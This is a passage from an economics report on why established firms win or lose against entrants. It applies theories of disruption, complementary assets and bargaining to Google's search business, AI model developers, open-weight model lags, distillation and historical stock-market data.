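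In Arrow's account, the incumbent sees the new product's value and decides that protecting the old one is more profitable. In Christensen's, senior managers never face that choice, because middle managers decide which proposals reach them. Suppose a project to improve the old product would add 30 a year, and a project for the new one would add 5, all from hobbyists. Middle managers put forward the first project because it suits their customers and profit targets, and they do not see that the 5 will grow to 70. When the newcomer moves up towards better customers, the incumbent again finds it more profitable to give up its worst customers than to fight for them.

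Whether an innovation is disruptive depends on the firm. The internet was a sustaining innovation for catalogue companies, which already sold at a distance, and a disruptive one for shops.

For firms facing disruption, Christensen and his co-authors recommend a separate unit with its own processes. They cite a newspaper that gave its digital business its own organisation from the start and kept its lead in the move from print. A separate unit addresses Christensen's problem better than Arrow's, because the parent's shareholders also own the subsidiary and lose when it takes the parent's sales. Igami's hypothetical split avoided this by making the two firms independent, so neither took account of the other's losses.

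Researchers dispute how often the theory holds. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested it in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each of the 77 examples in Christensen's two main books. They asked about four elements of the theory and did not mention disruption until the end.

| Element of the theory | Cases out of 77 where experts disputed it |
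|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four, mainly because only 17 showed overshoot, in which a product offers customers more than they need. When asked whether surgery had offered patients more than they needed before less invasive methods appeared, a health care expert wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death".

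The interviews suggested other reasons why established firms fail. Some carried heavy legacy costs, such as the pensions and health care that Bethlehem Steel had promised its workers. In at least 40 percent of cases, changed conditions had increased the advantages of size, which left room for only a few firms, old or new. In at least 30 percent, newcomers outnumbered incumbents. If 90 startups and 10 incumbents each have a 1 in 100 chance of finding the winning business model, a startup will find it nine times out of ten. Anyone counting only the winners would wrongly conclude that incumbents were bad at innovation.

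Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere responded in defense of the theory in Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. He counted more than 40 earlier articles that had tested the theory, objected that it has more than four elements, and thought 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The last objection is fair, since one expert's opinion decided most cases. But Christensen and his co-author had picked those cases to illustrate the theory, so they should have fit it unusually well.

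Christensen and his co-authors support their theory by testing its predictions. Michael Raynor, one of those co-authors, had researchers who did not know the outcomes classify 48 Intel ventures. The theory predicted better than chance which ones survived. Business students also picked the survivors more accurately after a short lesson in the theory. But about 10 percent of the ventures survived, so the result depends on roughly five successes. In a separate exercise, Christensen's predictions came true in four of six industries. His notable misses include his expectation that 1.8-inch drives would displace larger ones. Manufacturers later stopped making the 1.8-inch drives.

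Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on disruptive innovation and treats the theory's definitions and mechanisms as still unsettled. King and Baatartogtokh recommend using the theory as a warning about managers' blind spots, and the evidence supports that use better than it supports a general forecast that incumbents will fall. Many incumbents survive, and the economist Joshua Gans argues that this is often because they own other things that the newcomer needs.

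An entrant's timing affects whether the incumbent responds at all. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in *Management Science*, models this as a game in which an entrant chooses when to pay a fixed cost and enter with the new technology, and the incumbent then chooses when, if ever, to pay its own cost and switch. Both technologies improve as science advances, and each firm also gets better at whichever one it is using. An incumbent that switches gives up what it has learned about the old technology and starts behind the entrant on the new one.

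Entering early can keep the incumbent out by giving the entrant a longer lead. Waiting can also keep it out, because the incumbent meanwhile becomes more skilled at the old technology and has more to give up by switching. If the incumbent never responds, the entrant takes the market in either case. Often, though, the incumbent lets an early entrant gain customers while the new technology is poor, switches to it once it is good, and shares the market. The paper calls this "passing" disruption and argues that incumbents survive far more often in practice than Christensen's original theory suggests. In the model, the incumbent must drop the old technology when it adopts the new one, but many real incumbents can keep both.

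### Firms that want the new business and still fail

Some incumbents see the threat, invest in the new technology and lose anyway. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) traces one cause to how engineers divide up their work. An architectural innovation changes how a product's components fit together but leaves the components themselves much the same. A company that has made one design for years organises its teams around the components of that design. The teams know what to tell each other and what they can ignore, and much of this knowledge is unwritten habit. When the arrangement of the components changes, the old habits mislead the engineers, who don't notice because the components are familiar.

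"Architectural Innovation" (Henderson and Clark, 1990) takes its evidence from the machines that line up patterns on computer chips. Kasper Instruments led the market for a type that pressed the pattern against the chip. Canon then sold one that held the two a tiny distance apart. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own because it had nearly the same parts, missing that the small gap changed how those parts depended on one another. Kasper's mistake came from thinking it already had the new product, rather than from wanting to protect an old one.

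*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines IBM's entry into personal computers and Microsoft's response to the internet because both companies were well managed, had the necessary skills and soon recognised the importance of the new market. Each set up a separate group for it. IBM's personal-computer business grew to $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own. Microsoft's internet group grew to more than 4,000 employees, and its browser beat Netscape's. Both companies later merged the new group back into the old organisation. IBM lost control of the personal computer's technical standards and eventually left the business, and Microsoft gave up chances to build profitable businesses on the internet.

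Bresnahan and colleagues blame incumbents' failures on assets that a firm's businesses have to share, even when they are run separately. Reputation is the main example. A buyer who has trouble with a cheap IBM personal computer may think less of IBM's mainframes, so the mainframe managers want a say in what the personal-computer division sells and how soon. If mainframe customers value thorough testing and personal-computer buyers value low prices and quick releases, one reputation can't suit both. The managers of the old business built the asset and will fight over its use. Bresnahan and colleagues distinguish this conflict from cannibalisation because it caused trouble at IBM even before personal computers took any sales from mainframes.

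Conflicts of this kind can undo the efficiency effect. Suppose they cut the incumbent's profit from selling both products from 120 to 80. That is less than the 90 the two firms would earn between them as competitors, so the condition M > D_I + D_E no longer holds. Even when the incumbent is certain that a rival is coming, it has only 60 at stake (80 minus 20) against the entrant's 70. Two histories of firms that ran into trouble aren't enough to show how common this is, but they make it harder to assume that a large company with money, skill and a good reason to act will succeed.

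### Google, search and chatbots

Google earns most of its search revenue when people click on advertisements next to their results. A chatbot that answers in a paragraph leaves less room for advertisements and gives people less reason to click on anything. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters in early 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Replacing search with a chatbot might therefore have reduced Google's revenue while raising its costs.

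The record up to late 2022 fits Arrow's argument. Google used a transformer to interpret search queries from 2019, but in the five years after publishing the transformer design, it sold no product based on it that could rival search. Showalter and Edelson regard this as typical of technology monopolists, which they say withhold an invention as long as they can and then release it tied to the product they already sell. In Google's case, they write, that meant "search, instead of answers". Although they favour strict enforcement of competition law, they credit a competitor rather than a court with ending the delay.

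Google moved quickly after ChatGPT appeared, announcing Bard in February 2023, opening it to the public in March and merging its two main AI laboratories in April. The technology had not changed much in those months, but it had become certain that someone else would sell a chatbot, which in the example raises the incumbent's stake from somewhere above 20 up to 100. The efficiency effect predicts this response, and it suggests that Google's earlier delay came more from holding back than from being unable to compete.

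Google had reason to be cautious about its reputation as well as its profits. Language models state falsehoods confidently, and people use Google because they expect it to be right. When Bard's first advertisement included an error about a space telescope, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI's chatbot made similar mistakes with little harm to the company, which had no reputation for accuracy to protect. Google's name is a shared asset of the kind that Bresnahan and colleagues describe, since an error by the chatbot also harms search. The replacement effect and the shared reputation would both lead us to expect delay before November 2022, so we can't tell from the delay alone which mattered more.

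Henderson and Clark's theory fits one detail, the use of a new component inside an old design. But Google had a chatbot of the new design in its laboratories, and its quick response makes it unlikely that the company had misunderstood the product.

Christensen's theory has a mixed record here. ChatGPT began as a poor substitute for search, with no links, no recent news and unreliable facts, and people used it for things that search did badly, such as drafting letters and writing programs. This is how the theory says a new-market disruption should begin. It then predicts that the leading firm will ignore the newcomer or retreat from it, but Google did neither. In May 2024 it began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of results for American users, and a year later it gave all of them AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. Christensen and his co-authors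 do allow for this, since they say that incumbents often "cram" an innovation into their existing market and remove its disruptive potential. But if the theory covers both the incumbent that ignores the newcomer and the one that absorbs its invention, Google's case is weak evidence for it.

Alphabet's reported revenue from search and related advertising was $149 billion in 2021, $162 billion in 2022, $175 billion in 2023, $198 billion in 2024 and about $225 billion in 2025, the latest full year. It grew by 8 percent in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, and by 13 percent in each of the next two years. The 2025 increase of about $26 billion was roughly twice OpenAI's total revenue that year. Google's executives told investors that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much from advertising as searches without them.

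These figures contradict the prediction that chatbots would quickly destroy Google's search business. The business may have held up partly because chatbots first took the questions that earned Google least. Google says about four in five searches show no advertisements at the top of the page. Advertisers will pay far more to reach someone looking for a plumber than someone who wants help with an essay. OpenAI did not begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT until February 2026, so for the first three years it competed for Google's users but hardly for its advertisers.

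Revenue also leaves out costs. The Alphabet division that includes search and YouTube had an operating margin of 35 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2024, so the cost of AI answers had not yet reduced it. But Alphabet records much of the cost of developing its general AI models outside that division, so the reported margin is higher than it would be if the division were charged its full share.

In chatbots, Google recovered from its late start without taking the lead. It renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, and in October 2025 it reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. That same month, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Of the outcomes in *Disruptive Timing*, this looks most like the one in which an early entrant wins customers, the incumbent waits and then adopts the technology, and both stay in the market. Google has adopted the technology without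 giving up its old product, which should put it in a stronger position than the incumbent in the paper's model.

The most direct evidence of harm to search comes from Apple. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in the company's Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time, which he attributed to AI. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple's devices. If Cue was right, rising ad prices could still hide a loss of users for some time.

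A loss of this kind can take a long time to appear in a company's accounts. After its mistakes in personal computers, IBM remained for a time the world's largest and most profitable computer company because its mainframe business was still strong. Google's search revenue grew for three years after ChatGPT's release, so it did not collapse suddenly, but three years is too short to rule out a decline like IBM's. Google has an advantage IBM lacked, because its new and old products share data centres, research staff and, increasingly, a page.

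## Complementary assets and the bargaining over who gets paid

Complementary assets are what a firm needs, besides an innovation itself, to sell it profitably, such as Google's data centres and search page. An inventor without them has to build them, rent them or share its profits with a firm that owns them.

The British company EMI lost the market for CT scanners because it lacked complementary assets. Teece tells the story in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article on who profits from inventions. An EMI engineer, Godfrey Hounsfield, invented the scanner, which produces images of slices through the body, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals rarely owned such sophisticated equipment, so they needed training and reliable repairs, which EMI was not equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced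 medical equipment, and they could examine EMI's machine and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover, and General Electric later bought that business. EMI was also unlucky that the American government began requiring approval for such expensive purchases in 1977, which shrank the market.

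### How Teece predicts who profits

Teece argues that an inventor's profit depends on how easily others can copy the invention, whether the product's design has settled, and who owns the complementary assets.

Economists use "appropriability" to mean how well an innovator can keep others from copying. Teece calls it tight for Coca-Cola's syrup, whose formula is secret, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading about it. He thinks tight protection is rare. Patents work fairly well for new chemicals, but competitors can often design around other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how it works. Unwritten skill is harder to copy than written instructions, because rivals have to learn it from someone who has it.

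An innovator that is well protected from copying almost always profits for a while, since it has time to correct a bad design and acquire whatever else it needs. If copying is easy, more depends on whether the design has settled. In a new market, firms sell very different versions of the product, and sales are too small to justify specialized factories. Teece advises innovators at this stage to keep the design flexible and stay close to customers. De Havilland introduced its Comet jet airliner about two years before Boeing's 707, but the design had technical and commercial flaws, and the company had invested too much money and reputation in it to switch to a better one. Eventually buyers settle on a dominant design, such as the Model T among early cars. Firms then compete on price and invest in equipment and sales networks suited to that design.

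From then on, the owners of complementary assets can demand a large share of the profit if their assets are hard to replace. A factory that makes one running shoe can make nearly any other, so Teece calls it a generic asset, and the inventor of a new shoe can hire one on ordinary terms. An asset is specialised if either it depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on it, and cospecialised if both are true. Mazda's rotary engines needed repair shops equipped for them, and those shops needed Mazda's engines. Teece says that if one firm has a monopoly of a specialised asset and anyone can copy the innovation, that firm could conceivably take all the profit.

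He therefore advises innovators to rent generic assets but to own the critical specialised ones, or at least a minority stake in them if money is short. If they contract for a specialised asset instead, the partner may learn the technology and become a better-placed competitor.

### Whether to compete or make a deal

In 2003 the economists Joshua Gans and Scott Stern applied this framework to a choice startups face. A startup can sell its product itself and compete with established firms, or it can license the idea to one of them, form a partnership or sell the company. They argued that the choice depends on whether the startup can stop an established firm from copying its idea after seeing it, and on how much that firm's assets add to the product's value.

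| | Established firm's assets add little | Established firm's assets add a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Startup can prevent copying | Free to compete or to license | Make a deal |
| Startup cannot prevent copying | Compete, preferably before established firms notice | Make a deal, but only with a firm that has a reputation for fairness |

A startup that needs the assets but cannot prevent copying is in the most difficult position. A buyer won't pay for an idea it hasn't seen, and once it has seen the idea it no longer needs to pay. Arrow described this problem in the 1962 paper that introduced the replacement effect. Gans and Stern thought that a large firm that buys ideas regularly may still pay, because inventors would otherwise stop coming to it. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, stress that protection from copying and ownership of specialised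 assets must be considered together, because their interaction affects both imitation and the innovator's options.

### How the split changes with the alternatives

Suppose a startup has a new product and an established firm owns the sales network it needs. Together they would earn 100. Without a deal, the startup would earn 30 by selling the product itself and the owner would earn 10 from its existing business. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 60 over what they could earn apart. If they split the surplus equally, each gets 30 on top of what it would have earned alone, so the startup gets 60 and the owner 40. Write T for what they earn together, S for what the startup earns alone and O for what the owner earns alone. The startup's share is then

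S + (T − S − O) / 2.

The equal split is an assumption, and a side that needs a deal quickly would get less. But how good a deal each side gets depends mostly on what each could do without the other.

| Situation | Startup alone | Owner alone | Startup's share of 100 | Owner's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, no copying | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Two owners compete for the startup | 30 | 10 | up to 90 | as little as 10 |
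| The owner can copy the product | 30 | 60 | 35 | 65 |
| The copy also takes the startup's customers | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| The startup can rent a similar asset | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

If two owners have equally good sales networks, either would rather accept 11 than be left with 10, so their bidding can push the startup's share up to 90. The startup might do even better if its success with one owner would hurt the other. An owner that expected its earnings to fall from 10 to 4 if its rival won the startup would bid as much as 96.

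When the owner can copy the product, the threat alone moves 25 from the startup to the owner, even if the owner never releases the copy. If the copy would also take customers from the startup, leaving it with 10 instead of 30, the startup gets only 25.

A deal is not worth making if the two sides would earn less together than apart. Suppose the owner can copy the product, so the two would earn a combined 90 apart. Suppose also that conflicts inside the established firm, like those that hurt IBM's personal-computer business, would cut their joint earnings under a deal from 100 to 85. No split of 85 could satisfy both sides, so they would compete.

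### The case that old moats will protect the model developers

Investors use "moat" to mean an advantage that keeps rivals out. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applies Teece's framework to the firms that develop large AI models. It concludes that a few established firms will control the model layer, and that entrants will mostly build applications on top of other firms' models, as app developers do on smartphones.

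They first argue that patents and secrecy will not keep capable newcomers out for long. Google published the transformer, patent offices work slowly, and much AI research may be too abstract to patent. Their main evidence is Llama, which Meta offered only to approved researchers in early 2023. Within about a week somebody had posted its weights online, and within a month programmers had produced a series of improved versions. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models that startups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

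That spring a Google employee's memo leaked under the title "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". The employee warned that outsiders were using $100 and 13-billion-parameter models to do things in weeks that Google struggled to do in months with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that the outsiders had caught up. In a test of kidney medicine, for instance, GPT-4 and Claude 2 did far better than open models. Llama's spread also did not stop customers from adopting OpenAI's and Google's products.

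The paper is less consistent on copying than its headline claim implies. Its detailed discussion says pioneers have tight protection for now, because they can keep weights, training data and methods secret and because training a model takes skill that isn't written down. The paper predicts that this protection will weaken as engineers change jobs.

The second step is that developing and selling a model requires other assets, of which the paper discusses six.

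| Asset | Why it might keep entrants out |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Meta's planned 350,000 Nvidia chips would have cost about $10 billion |
| Capacity to run models for users | By one rough estimate, a week of running ChatGPT cost more than training GPT-4 |
| Safety and governance | Strict rules would favour firms that already have the staff and procedures |
| Benchmarks, the tests that measure models | Established developers help to create them |
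| Training data | Perhaps only rich firms can afford licences for copyrighted work |
| Data network effects | Users' corrections improve the model, which attracts more users |

The paper treats the last of these as a possibility that nobody could yet confirm. The third step of its argument is that large established firms control these complementary assets, or soon will. If so, an entrant with models as good as theirs still can't sell them on good terms.

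Incumbents could control the complementary assets without confining entrants to applications. Established firms might own all the world's computing power and still compete to rent it out, which would let a startup bargain one owner against another. To conclude that entrants will be confined to applications, we must also assume that the owners will refuse to deal with them or will have so few competitors that they can charge nearly everything a startup earns.

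### Gans's reply

Gans agrees that models are hard to protect and that complementary assets often save incumbents, but he objects that nobody yet knows which assets will matter. In the 1990s he and many others expected the internet's winners to be the telephone companies, which owned the wires into people's homes. Regulators worked to open those networks to competitors and largely succeeded, but by then nobody thought the telephone companies were winning. Google, which did not exist when regulators began, had won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was finding things. Yahoo and LookSmart had worked on the same problem, but they made money by keeping visitors on their own pages, so they were reluctant to send them elsewhere.

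Teece's own writing gives Gans some support. In the 1980s he credited the success of IBM's personal computer to complementary assets rather than technology, and thought IBM might have "irreversibly eclipsed Apple". IBM later left that business, which shows that even the founder of the theory had trouble identifying the lasting asset while the market was young.

But the telephone story is also compatible with the paper. Telephone companies may have captured little of the internet's value because regulators made them share their wires. That would support the paper's proposal to give entrants shared access to computing power and other infrastructure. Gans also readily admits that he can't identify AI's biggest problem, so his argument gives us reason to expect a surprise but doesn't help us predict what it will be.

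Azoulay and colleagues cite Gans and concede that the decisive assets may not have appeared yet. They write that a few firms would still dominate in that case, but these could be new firms. Gans expects a single winner, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about which firms will lead rather than how many.

### Entrants that rented what they lacked

OpenAI and Anthropic are entrants compared with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and neither stayed in the application layer. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest among public models on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare developers.

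Both firms reached the frontier largely on computing power rented from established cloud companies. The example with two bidders helps explain why they could rent it, since each cloud company risked losing customers if the best models were available only from a competitor. Data centres full of AI chips can also train any developer's models, although moving between types of chip takes work. For a model developer, these data centres are closer to Teece's generic assets than General Electric's service network was for EMI. Teece adds that assets in fixed supply can become bottlenecks, so a shortage of chips would still give chip owners power over price.

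In the paper's defense, it often uses "incumbent" for any leading developer of models, including OpenAI. On that reading, it correctly predicted a concentrated industry. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial suppliers of closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private. But when the question is whether new firms can capture the gains, OpenAI and Anthropic must count as entrants, and the prediction fails.

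Owners of computing power are also developing their own models. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026), which sells Anthropic's models and has invested in the company, released Ergo, an open-weight model. Amazon tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo scored 65.4, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 80.8, but ahead of both companies' previous generation of models. In the bargaining example, Ergo raises what the owner earns alone, which improves Amazon's position even if it never stops selling Anthropic's models. This holds whether or not Amazon learned anything from Anthropic.

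### How long a lead in models lasts

Raschka's December 2026 estimate measures how quickly rivals catch up with the best closed models. For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a public closed model had scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
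| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag then grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. By December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These five releases show no steady trend. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make the true gap wider.

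Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a larger gap for cybersecurity alone.

Open-weight models may also look closer to closed models on well-known tests than they are in new work. On DeepSWE, a common programming test, Amazon measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 71. On Amazon's held-out software tasks, Kimi scored 58.6, more than 20 points below both. Amazon had a reason to make Kimi look weaker than its own model, Ergo, but none to make two closed competitors look so much stronger than Ergo. A likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests that everyone uses.

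A lead of three to six months is very short, since imitators of earlier products typically needed years. The developer from the start of the report spent $1 billion on training, earned $3 on every million tokens and needed to sell about 333 trillion tokens to recover its money. If an equally capable open-weight model ended that profit after 93 days, the developer would have to sell 3.6 trillion tokens a day to break even. With a lead of 177 days, it would have to sell 1.9 trillion a day.

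However, the profit does not vanish as soon as an equal model appears. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5 when Moonshot launched it. Many customers still bought closed models. The reason, according to Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. A closed developer can charge a high price for what only its model can do, but it has to keep paying for new models to stay ahead.

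### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The imitator sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It does not need the stronger model's weights or training data, so keeping those secret gives no protection against distillation. Teece's point about secrecy applies directly, because a developer can't sell answers without showing them to buyers. A developer can keep its best model off the market, but then it earns nothing from that model.

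OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, although distillation is common and not itself illegal. Both companies have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation and open-weight models from Chinese laboratories, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

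In a Reuters report from November 2026, an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. If the American official is right, enforcing a ban on distillation would lengthen the lead of closed models and let their developers keep more of the value. If distillation is a minor factor, a ban would change little. The lag figures can't settle this, because rivals could be three months behind either by copying or by being nearly as good at research.

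Distillation weakens another of the six assets, since an imitator can train on a rival's answers instead of buying or collecting data. Feedback from the rival's users is an asset the imitator can't get this way. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback. An open-weight developer is at a disadvantage because other firms run its model, so it may never learn how people use the model.

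Three of the other assets have been easier to obtain than the paper suggested. When Meta released an open-weight model in October 2026, seven hosting services offered it on the first day, so a developer can rely on others if it lacks the capacity to run its own models. Independent testers such as Epoch AI rank everybody's models, so a newcomer can prove its quality. Safety restrictions have sometimes worked against established developers. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, said it had defended itself against a cyberattack with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. That is one company's experience, and the rules could still change. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla favours open models, but such a ban is one way safety rules could strengthen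 closed developers.

### Whether Meta still gives its models away

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for competition was a single "rogue" giant that would release its models for its own reasons, and they had Meta in mind. Such a firm might benefit from outsiders' improvements, attract researchers, or make its money from other products. Meta makes its money from advertising, which brings in $59.36 billion a quarter according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. A free model from Meta also helps startups bargain with closed developers, because it gives the startups a better alternative to a deal.

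The paper warned that Meta might change its terms, and Gans rejected the idea that a giant company would be generous. Both doubts proved reasonable. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had argued that releasing a model gave away little advantage, because competitors had similar ones. But Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* noted signs that he might keep the most advanced models closed. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own applications and a paid service, without releasing the weights.

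Meta then partly reversed itself. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, and promised more, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In October it released the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model without charge. The claim in the title held for less than seven weeks, until Amazon released Ergo. On Amazon's held-out software tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 28.1, compared with 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for Kimi.

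*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model that helps explain why a developer might open, close and reopen. In it, a developer chooses its fee and how much to disclose, knowing that a rival model will arrive later. Disclosure makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, so an application company uses it more. Some of what the company reuses, such as published tools, also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt, but the company gains experience that is useful only with the first model, which makes switching less attractive.

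If that experience counts for little, the developer can't keep the customer, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the experience matters more, the developer discloses less to keep the customer. When experience matters a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and becomes more open again, because heavy use now will keep the customer later. Meta fits this only loosely, since it earns its money from advertising, not fees, but the economic model shows that openness can be a commercial decision that changes with the competition. It also shows that a law requiring full openness can backfire, because the developer may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, and the application company then adapts the AI model less than before.

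Other firms, mostly Chinese, have taken over the role that the paper gave to Meta. They include startups, which the paper did not expect to compete at this level. Lambert's (2026) timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* lists four from Meta between February 2023 and July 2024 and none in the next two years. Chinese companies made nine of the ten releases listed from December 2024 to July 2026. Some of these companies, such as Alibaba, are giants, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are startups.

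Alibaba and Amazon have a motive for giving models away that fits Teece's theory closely. Both sell cloud computing, so a free model can bring them revenue from an asset they control. Alibaba, for instance, charges for running its Qwen models, and outsiders had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of them by August 2026. A cloud company that gives away a good model also reduces the profits of companies that depend on selling models, including startups that rent its computers.

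## Who gained from electricity, computers, the internet and cloud software

A cloud company that gives models away is using an established business to defend its position against newer firms. Older companies also had to defend themselves against electricity and the computer, and economists have measured how they fared using American share prices going back to 1885. In these studies, an incumbent is any company whose shares already traded on an exchange when the technology arrived, whatever it sold, and an entrant is one that joined the stock market later. A railway and a typewriter maker were both incumbents when the computer arrived.

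### Listed companies after the computer arrived

American share prices collapsed in 1973 and 1974 and stayed low for about ten years. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, blamed the arrival of information technology. In their model, new equipment destroys the value of old equipment, but only after a delay. They argued that investors in the early 1970s foresaw that listed companies were not ready for computers and that firms not yet listed would bring the technology in, so they marked down the listed companies at once.

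*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) puts the value of the US stock market at 113 percent of annual output in 1968, 45 percent in 1974 and 132 percent in 1996. Companies already listed in 1968 contributed less than one-fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996.

Incumbents could still have held a much larger share of the market's total value than of its growth. Suppose they were worth 40 out of a total of 50 in 1981, and the total rose by 90 over the next fifteen years. If incumbents contributed 18 of the 90, or 20 percent, and entrants the rest, incumbents would end with 58 out of 140, or 41 percent.

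Whether computers caused the collapse is harder to establish, since oil prices quadrupled in the same months and inflation was high. Jovanovic replies that shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others, while the industries that later used computers most fell furthest. Households also saved less, which is odd after losing money on shares unless they expected higher incomes later. But the explanation requires remarkable foresight from investors, since Intel had sold its first microprocessor only in 1971 and Microsoft did not yet exist.

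Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, looked for the effect company by company. They estimated how the change in a company's share price related to the combination of its years since listing, as of 1970, and the share of information technology in its industry's capital in 2001. Their estimates allow a comparison between a company listed for 40 years by 1970 and one newly listed that year, both in an industry where information technology later made up 10 percent of capital.

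| Change in share price from 1970 to | Older company's price relative to the newer one's | Companies in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | about 60% higher | 2,218 |
| 1980 | about 14% higher | 1,814 |
| 1985 | about 10% lower | 1,367 |
| 1990 | about 31% lower | 981 |
| 1995 | about 40% lower | 843 |

Jovanovic and Rousseau had expected older companies in computer-heavy industries to do worse throughout. For the first decade the older companies did better, and the estimates for 1980 and 1985 are too imprecise to show whether age helped or hurt. The penalty for age in these industries is statistically reliable in 1990 but only marginally so in 1995. In an industry that used no information technology, the older company would have been 8 percent behind in 1995, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

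The penalty may also be smaller than it looks. Share prices leave out dividends, which older companies tend to pay more generously. A gap of 40 percent over 25 years is about 2 percent a year, so an older company with a dividend yield two percentage points higher each year would have matched the newer one. Missing companies could also bias the result in either direction. More than half had left the sample by 1995, some because they failed and others because they were bought, often at a good price.

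### How electricity compares

Jovanovic and Rousseau start each era in the year the technology reached a 1 percent share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity (measured by motor power) and 1971 for computers (measured by capital). They repeated their test on 56 companies from 1894 to 1899 and found no effect of age. This is weak evidence that electricity did not harm old companies, because computers did not visibly harm them in the first five years of the computer era either.

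Longer comparisons suggest that new companies gained ground in both the electricity and computer eras. The share of total stock market value held by newly listed firms surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. The average age of the most valuable companies normally rises as the same firms stay on top, but in both eras it levelled off or fell because younger companies were replacing the leaders.

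Other evidence is less favourable to new firms. The industries that electrified most and those that bought the most computers had slightly more new listings, but both relationships could be due to chance. New firms may have listed in these years partly because selling shares was easy. Small companies did no better against large ones in the two eras than at other times. Small American companies outperformed large ones by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982, but large ones then did better, and by 1990 the ratio between the two groups' share prices was back at its 1968 level. Jovanovic thinks hostile takeovers and pay in share options forced the managers of large companies to adapt. Jovanovic and Rousseau sum up the evidence that young firms do better as "mixed, but positive overall".

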